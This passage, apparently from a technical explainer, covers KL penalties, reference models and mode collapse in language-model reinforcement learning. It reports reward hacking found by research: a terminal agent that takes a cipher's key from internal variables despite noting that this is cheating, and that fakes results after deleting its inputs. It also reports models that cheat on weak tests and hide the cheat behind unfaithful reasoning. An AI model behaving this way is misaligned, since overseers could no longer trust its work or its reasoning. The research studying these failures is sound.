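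The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select for a more playful style, produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same tasks and found that, in 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage this personality scored outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without.

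That reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy style, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which the model writes the word more often because it is rewarded, and some of those responses become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the word still more likely. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

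OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added an instruction against goblins to its coding tool's prompt.

Here too, OpenAI discloses nothing about a KL penalty. But the feedback loop would weaken such a penalty in any recipe that takes its reference model from supervised fine-tuning, because the divergence would be measured from a model that already has the fault. If the reference model mentions goblins in one response out of a thousand, a policy that always mentions them has a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats from it. After fine-tuning on such a policy's output, the new reference model might mention them in one response out of ten, and the minimum divergence would fall to 2.3 nats.

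### Why answers become less varied

A policy can also lose variety while every response it writes remains good. Suppose the reference model divides its probability evenly among ten correct solutions and the policy writes only one of them. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. At a β of 0.001, a value common in recent work on reasoning, the KL penalty subtracts 0.0023 points from the reward.

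GX-Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, argue that this loss of variety often follows from the objective itself, even with perfect training. They start from the formula for the best penalised policy and compare two responses, which removes the normalising constant:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

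If the reference model gives two responses the same probability, only the difference in reward determines how much more likely the trained model is to write one than the other, and a small β magnifies that difference. With a β of 0.001, a lead of 0.1 points makes the better response about 10⁴³ times as probable. If the two responses were poems of nearly equal quality, the model would write the same one every time.

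When the rewards are equal, as they are for correct answers in mathematics, the last term disappears, and the best policy keeps the reference model's proportions at every β. If one correct method is 19 times as common as another before training, it should stay 19 times as common afterwards, and weakening the penalty won't raise the rarer one's share.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to answer with either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was formatted correctly. With an ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one of the two answers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

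The formula explains why 1 had the advantage, but not why 2 vanished, since equal rewards should have preserved the original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplies a likely reason. A real network can't represent the ideal policy exactly, so training has to choose among imperfect ones, and with a small β any gain in correctness outweighs a loss of variety. Suppose that a varied policy is correct 99 per cent of the time at 1 nat from the reference model, while a narrow one is correct 99.9 per cent of the time at 4 nats:

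| β | Varied policy, reward minus penalty | Narrow policy, reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.959 |
| 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.995 |

Writing one familiar answer is an easy way to avoid occasional mistakes, so the narrow policy wins once β falls below 0.003.

### Ways to keep more answers

The reverse KL divergence tolerates missing responses, but GX-Chen and colleagues find that penalising the forward divergence instead doesn't reliably help. With a forward penalty, the best policy is proportional to π_ref/(Λ − *r*), where Λ is a constant larger than any reward, and responses with equal rewards again keep their original proportions. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), however, proposes other divergences as a remedy for a frequent result of training with verifiable rewards, in which a model gets more answers right on its first attempt but becomes less likely to succeed at least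 once in many attempts.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes mode collapse to the reward term instead. Its method divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so the reward shrinks as the outcome becomes more common. The KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and only controls how close the policy stays to its reference. *SAGE* keeps the penalty, because removing it can let a model exploit flaws in the reward, but reshapes the reference distribution using signals such as the model's uncertainty.

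GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for good responses. Among the good responses in a batch, it picks the one that the reference model finds most probable, *z*, and gives every good response *y* the reward

$$r(z) + \beta\big(\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

The extra reward exactly offsets a good response's lower probability under the reference model, so all good responses become equally probable under the best policy. If the reference model writes 1 nine times as often as 2, the answer 2 gets a reward of 1.22 instead of 1.00 at a β of 0.1. In many runs of the number test with MARA, the model learned to write both numbers about equally often.

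The gains on harder tasks were smaller. On creative questions, a separate reward model gave the two versions of MARA average scores of 1.45 and 1.60, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. The two versions produced 4.1 and 4.6 distinct answers, compared with 4.0 for GRPO (the standard error was about 0.25), and did not improve on a measure of variety in meaning. In one drug design task, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, while the usual method found 6,569.

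MARA also weakens some of the reference model's protection, because it treats every response that scores above the threshold as good. In the earlier example of a plain answer, a better answer and a string of emojis, with a threshold of 2 and β of 1, the emojis have a mistaken score of 8, so MARA raises their reward to 21.8 to make up for their tiny reference probability. The best policy then writes them 39 per cent of the time, as often as the better answer. The ordinary penalty kept their probability below one in a million. In practice, MARA changes only the rewards of responses that the policy has sampled, and early in training the policy would almost never sample a one-in-a-billion string. The problem also hardly arises when the reward checks answers reliably.

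## Why do many recent training recipes omit the reference model?

A learned reward model scores every string, including strings that no labeller ever saw. A *verifiable reward* instead comes from a check, such as running unit tests on a program or comparing a final answer with the known one. In the simplest case, a response gets 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so a string of emojis gets 0 regardless of its length.

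The check also removes the small gains in reward that could lead a policy to add more and more emojis. In the earlier example, each extra emoji added half a point. With unit tests, a working program gets 1 with or without an emoji in its comments, so training doesn't favor either version. One main purpose of the KL penalty was to keep the policy near text that the reward model scores accurately. If a check is accurate on any text, the penalty is no longer needed for that purpose, but it still has its drawbacks.

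### What the penalty costs

With a pass-or-fail reward, the formula for the best penalised policy becomes simple. It multiplies the reference probability of every correct response by *e*^(1/β) and then rescales, so the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\; e^{1/\beta}$$

Here *q* is the starting model's share of correct answers and *p* is the best policy's share. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* suggests working backwards from the share of correct answers that a developer wants, because that number is easier to interpret than β. For a problem that the starting model solves once in 1,000 attempts, the formula gives:

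| β | Correct answers under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% |

In theory, then, a β of 0.05 does almost no harm. The best policy only has to keep the starting model's correct responses and drop the rest, which takes a KL divergence of at most ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats.

A real network probably needs far more divergence, because it can't run the hidden tests while it writes and discard the responses that fail. To succeed more often, it has to change how it writes throughout the response, for instance by planning for longer or checking its work, and each change adds to the divergence. If these changes average 0.01 nats per token over 30,000 tokens, they total 300 nats. Even a β of 0.001 would then subtract 0.3 points from a reward of 1.

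Some teams omit the reference model because they don't have enough GPU memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, reports that the policy and the reference model did not fit together in the memory of two H100 GPUs, so the team removed the penalty and trained without the reference model.

### A terminal agent trained at a β of zero

*Tmax* (2026), by Ivison, Yin and colleagues including Lambert, describes an open recipe for training *terminal agents*, language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer's terminal and reading the results. The team generated 13,565 tasks, each with its own test program, and trained Qwen models on them with β set to zero. The policy makes 32 attempts at each task, each with up to 64 commands and 65,536 tokens.

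Here is the share of tasks that the models solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of hard terminal tasks:

| Parameters | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.5% | 9.4% |
| 4 billion | 16.5% | 25.1% |
| 9 billion | 21.0% | 33.0% |
| 27 billion | 42.7% | 44.9% |

The largest model started from a newer Qwen version, which had probably already received more training of this kind.

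In the paper's first version, from June 2026, the team report that these runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. Adding a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but gave a lower overall reward than training without one. They don't state the β or the rewards, so the paper doesn't show how large the trade-off was or whether an even smaller β would have avoided it. Instability grew in conversations where the model took more than ten turns and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than five.

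*Terminal-RSI* (2026), another paper on terminal agents, also uses PPO with no KL penalty. A related approach keeps a penalty but measures it from a moving starting point. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a loss of this type that it names after Kimi, the language models of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In each round, the loss averages

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - r(x,y) + b(x)\right)^2$$

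over responses from π_t, the policy at the start of that round. The baseline *b* is roughly the average reward for the prompt, and η sets the size of the step. The loss is smallest when each response's log-ratio equals η times its advantage. With an η of 0.1 and a quarter of the attempts correct, a correct response should become 7.8 per cent more probable and a wrong one 2.5 per cent less probable. The next round measures change from the new policy, so no frozen model enters the calculation.

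### Checks can be wrong too

A check rules out gibberish more reliably than it rules out cheating. Ivison and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to inspect their original 14,601 tasks. It classified 76.4 per cent as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9 per cent as giving away the answer. It found no fault in only 7.7 per cent. They used the same model to repair 12,440 of the faulty tasks and dropped the other 1,036.

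Their trained 9-billion-parameter model still cheated occasionally, as in two benchmark attempts that both scored zero. In one, it had to recover a cipher's secret key by attacking the cipher, but it imported the key from the program's internal variables. It wrote in its reasoning that this was cheating, then submitted the solution anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, then made placeholder files and wrote the results by hand.

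A KL penalty is poorly suited to preventing this kind of failure, because a line of code that imports a variable is ordinary and the reference model may give it a fairly high probability. Better tests address the problem directly.

### Drift from the model that wrote the samples

Recipes without a reference model still limit how far the policy moves, but they measure the distance from the model that generated the current batch. Large training systems use one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute gradients. These programs round numbers differently, so they can assign different probabilities to a token even with identical parameters. The parameters often differ too. In the TMax runs, a response could come from a policy up to four steps old.

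If the policy's probabilities move too far from those of the policy that wrote the samples, it trains on responses that no longer represent what it would write. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the effect in small models trained from scratch, which have no earlier model to serve as a reference. Its version of GRPO penalised this divergence with a β of 0.04. Without the penalty, the error rose during training when the reward came only at the end of a task.

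*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proposes the method that TMax uses, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO). PPO looks at the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. DPPO looks at how much probability has moved. In its simplest form, it compares the policy π with the sampling model μ on the sampled token and ignores an update if

$$|\pi(y_t) - \mu(y_t)| > \delta$$

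and the update would push the two further apart. It always allows updates that bring them back together. TMax sets δ to 0.1.

Two tokens from the paper show how the rules differ:

| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when sampled | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Current probability | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Probability moved | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| PPO, range 0.8 to 1.2 | Stops a further rise | Allows a further fall |
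| DPPO, δ = 0.1 | Allows a further rise | Stops a further fall |

The rare token is still rare after its probability rises a hundredfold. The fall in the common token's probability matters much more, because it raises the chance of writing a different token at that point from 1 to 20 per cent. PPO's rule therefore slows harmless changes while still allowing some changes that alter the text a great deal.

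The DPPO team tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should reach 100 per cent. Methods with no limit on how far each update could move the model collapsed, even at a very low learning rate, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. DPPO measures its limit from the probabilities that actually produced the samples. Many training programs instead recalculate the old policy's probabilities in the training software and measure from those. When the team made only that change, DPPO collapsed too. Leaving out the recalculation can also cut the computation needed for training by about a quarter.

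The damage came from at most 0.5 per cent of updates, which the team call bad updates. In these, training on a poorly rewarded response lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5. Blocking only these updates stabilised a run with no other limits, but blocking only drops of more than 0.8 did not. The team suspect that penalising a token to which the model gives a very high probability damages what the model has learned about language.

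These results suggest why the KL penalty softened the collapses in TMax. Penalizing distance from a frozen reference model slows all change, including harmful change, but doesn't measure the gap between the two programs. Shah and colleagues may have seen something similar in their asynchronous runs, which were unstable without a penalty and stable with two versions of it. Limiting the gap directly addresses the cause and still lets the policy move away from its starting point over many steps.

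### How far does a policy move without a penalty?

DPPO's limit, like PPO's, moves with each batch, so it doesn't bound the model's total distance from its starting point. A pass-or-fail reward can still keep that distance small by itself.

On the problem that the starting model solves once in 1,000 attempts, each round of the exact Kimi update with an η of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *e*^0.1. The policy succeeds half the time after 70 rounds and 99 per cent of the time after 116. All correct responses earn the same reward, so their relative proportions don't change. The policy approaches the starting model with its wrong answers removed, and its KL divergence approaches a limit of 6.9 nats. In the earlier example with a learned reward, the policy that always wrote emojis had moved 20.7 nats, and a longer string might have scored higher.

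In GRPO, a group of 32 attempts at a task also contributes nothing to the update if all of them pass or all fail, because every advantage is then zero. During training on the TMax tasks, roughly 40 per cent of the groups contained no success, and the program discarded them. A reward model almost never gives 32 different responses exactly the same score, so small differences in score almost always keep changing the model.

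Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) generalize this observation in *RL's Razor*. They claim that among the solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. They prove a version of this claim for pass-or-fail rewards, under conditions that a real neural network doesn't strictly meet. Their main interest is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses old abilities while learning new ones.

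They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task they trained some models with SFT and others with GRPO, using a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings and tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. As the GRPO models improved on the new task, their scores elsewhere hardly changed. The SFT models made similar improvements, but their scores elsewhere clearly fell, most sharply in mathematics.

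To find out what predicts forgetting, the team ran a much smaller experiment. They first trained a simple network to recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even label for an even digit, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

Many networks can solve this task perfectly. Suppose that, for a 4, the original network assigns a probability of 0.5 to "4", 0.1 to "8" and the remaining 0.4 to the odd digits. The nearest distribution with perfect accuracy keeps the original proportions among even digits, with 83 per cent on "4" and 17 per cent on "8", and is 0.51 nats from the original. If the SFT examples label every 4 as "8", the network has to move 2.3 nats to reach the same accuracy.

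The team compared several measures of change by their *R*², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explains:

| Measure of change | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence, averaged over the original network's outputs | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence, the direction that the RLHF penalty uses | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Change in the network's parameters, best of three measures | 0.58 |

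A network trained by SFT on the perfect answers nearest to the original model's forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, so forgetting depended on how far training moved the network from the original model rather than on the algorithm. In another comparison, methods that learned from the policy's own samples stayed closer to the original model than methods that learned from fixed examples, whether or not the methods also used wrong answers.

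The relationship is weaker in language models, where forward KL divergence had an *R*² of 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO moved less and forgot less than SFT, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52 (an *R*² of about 0.27). Some models in that study moved further but forgot less.

TMax provides similar evidence. In the paper's first version, the 9-billion-parameter model was trained on terminal work but also improved from 44.0 to 53.5 per cent on a software-repair benchmark and from 73.3 to 91.1 per cent on competition mathematics. Both draw on skills that terminal work also exercises, though, so they are a mild test of forgetting.

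None of this protects a policy from a bad reward model. If gibberish has the single highest score, it is also the nearest optimum, so the policy will still learn to produce it.

### Many equally good policies

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that a pass-or-fail reward has infinitely many best policies and no way to choose among them. Even when the check is perfect, a small penalty can provide a way to choose. In the paper's toy example, the starting model gives five responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three are correct.

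| Policy | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses in their original proportions: 20%, 44% and 36% | 1 | 0.69 |
| Always the first response | 1 | 2.30 |

The objective scores these policies equally when β is zero, but scores the first one higher for any positive β. As β shrinks towards zero, the best penalised policy approaches that first policy.

In exact training, as in the Kimi calculation, an unpenalised policy ends with the same proportions because it starts with them and training never changes them. Real training uses a limited number of samples, so the policy may by chance sample one correct method more often than another. That method then gains probability and appears more often in the next batch, and without a penalty nothing pulls the proportions back toward their starting values.

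*ReToolSQL* (2026) reports a loss of variety that fits this account. Its policy, a small Gemma 4 model, learned to translate questions into database queries. With β at zero, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within the first 40 steps and stayed low, and accuracy soon stopped improving. In a second run, β was 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero from then on, so the run needed the reference model for only 80 steps. Entropy fell more slowly, and accuracy kept rising well past the point where the first run had levelled off.

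However, the penalty can easily fail. With a small β, a real network can still settle on a single answer, as it did in nearly all the penalised runs of GX-Chen and colleagues.

### Reasoning that no check reads

Models trained on verifiable rewards usually write out their reasoning before they answer, but only the answer is checked. Fluent English reasoning and a mixture of languages and symbols receive the same reward if both lead to the right answer. This protects against gibberish in the answer, but not in the thousands of tokens before it. Lambert lists switching between languages among the signs of too much optimisation, but there are few measurements of how often reasoning becomes unreadable with and without a reference model.

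A KL penalty should favour readable reasoning, since the reference model assigns little probability to unreadable text, but readable reasoning isn't necessarily honest. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models on programming problems with deliberately weak tests. A program could pass by cheating, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The prompt included a description of the cheats and an instruction not to use them.

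Most runs learned to cheat anyway, at β values of 0 (no penalty), 0.005 and 0.02. In a wider set of runs with the open model Olmo 32B, lower values, including 0, led to cheating sooner.

However, Golechha and colleagues found more *unfaithful* reasoning with the penalty when they compared runs at a β of 0 and 0.02. The model reasoned as if it intended to solve the problem, then submitted a cheat it had not mentioned, although the prompt asked for faithful reasoning. The effect appeared in Olmo 32B and in the 7-billion-parameter version, where the two runs cheated at similar rates. One sentence in the appendix calls the run with the higher penalty "better", which contradicts the paper's summary and the captions of both comparisons. The team caution that they have not repeated the comparison with more random seeds.

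The penalty itself may explain this. Passing the tests earned 4 points. Suppose the reference model, after ordinary reasoning, would add a cheat once in a million responses, which corresponds to 13.8 nats. At a β of 0.02, the penalty for this cheat is 0.28 points, which leaves 3.72. If reasoning that openly plans the cheat is 30 nats less probable than ordinary reasoning, the penalty for that reasoning alone is 0.6 points, so cheating openly leaves at most 3.40. The penalty therefore favors keeping the reasoning as it was and changing only the final code. At a β of zero, both versions earn all 4 points.

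The team also tracked gibberish in the smaller model's two runs, but they discuss only the difference in faithfulness. The penalty made no clear difference on a set of tests for harmful or deceptive behaviour, where the smaller model averaged 4.0 per cent after training without a penalty and 4.3 per cent at a β of 0.02.

### Where the reward is still learned

No program can check whether a summary is helpful or a story is moving, so training for such tasks still depends on reward models or on language models acting as judges. The penalty can still help with these rewards, as it did in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on general instructions. However, Xu and colleagues could leave it out after making their reward model pessimistic.

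The DPPO team also tried their method with a learned reward, training Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on conversational prompts and scoring the responses with a Skywork reward model. DPPO raised the learned score faster and further than GRPO with both models. A higher learned score alone could be over-optimisation, but the Qwen model also won 80.9 per cent of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after a correction for length. The experiment compares two limits on each step, so it doesn't show how a frozen reference model would affect the results.

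In one respect, DPPO's rule protects less than PPO's clip when the reward is wrong. Suppose a policy adds an emoji 2 per cent of the time and the reward model overrates emojis. If each batch raises that probability by a fifth, the most PPO's clip allows, it passes one half after 18 batches. Under DPPO's rule, with a limit of 0.1 on the probability moved per batch, it could pass one half after 5.
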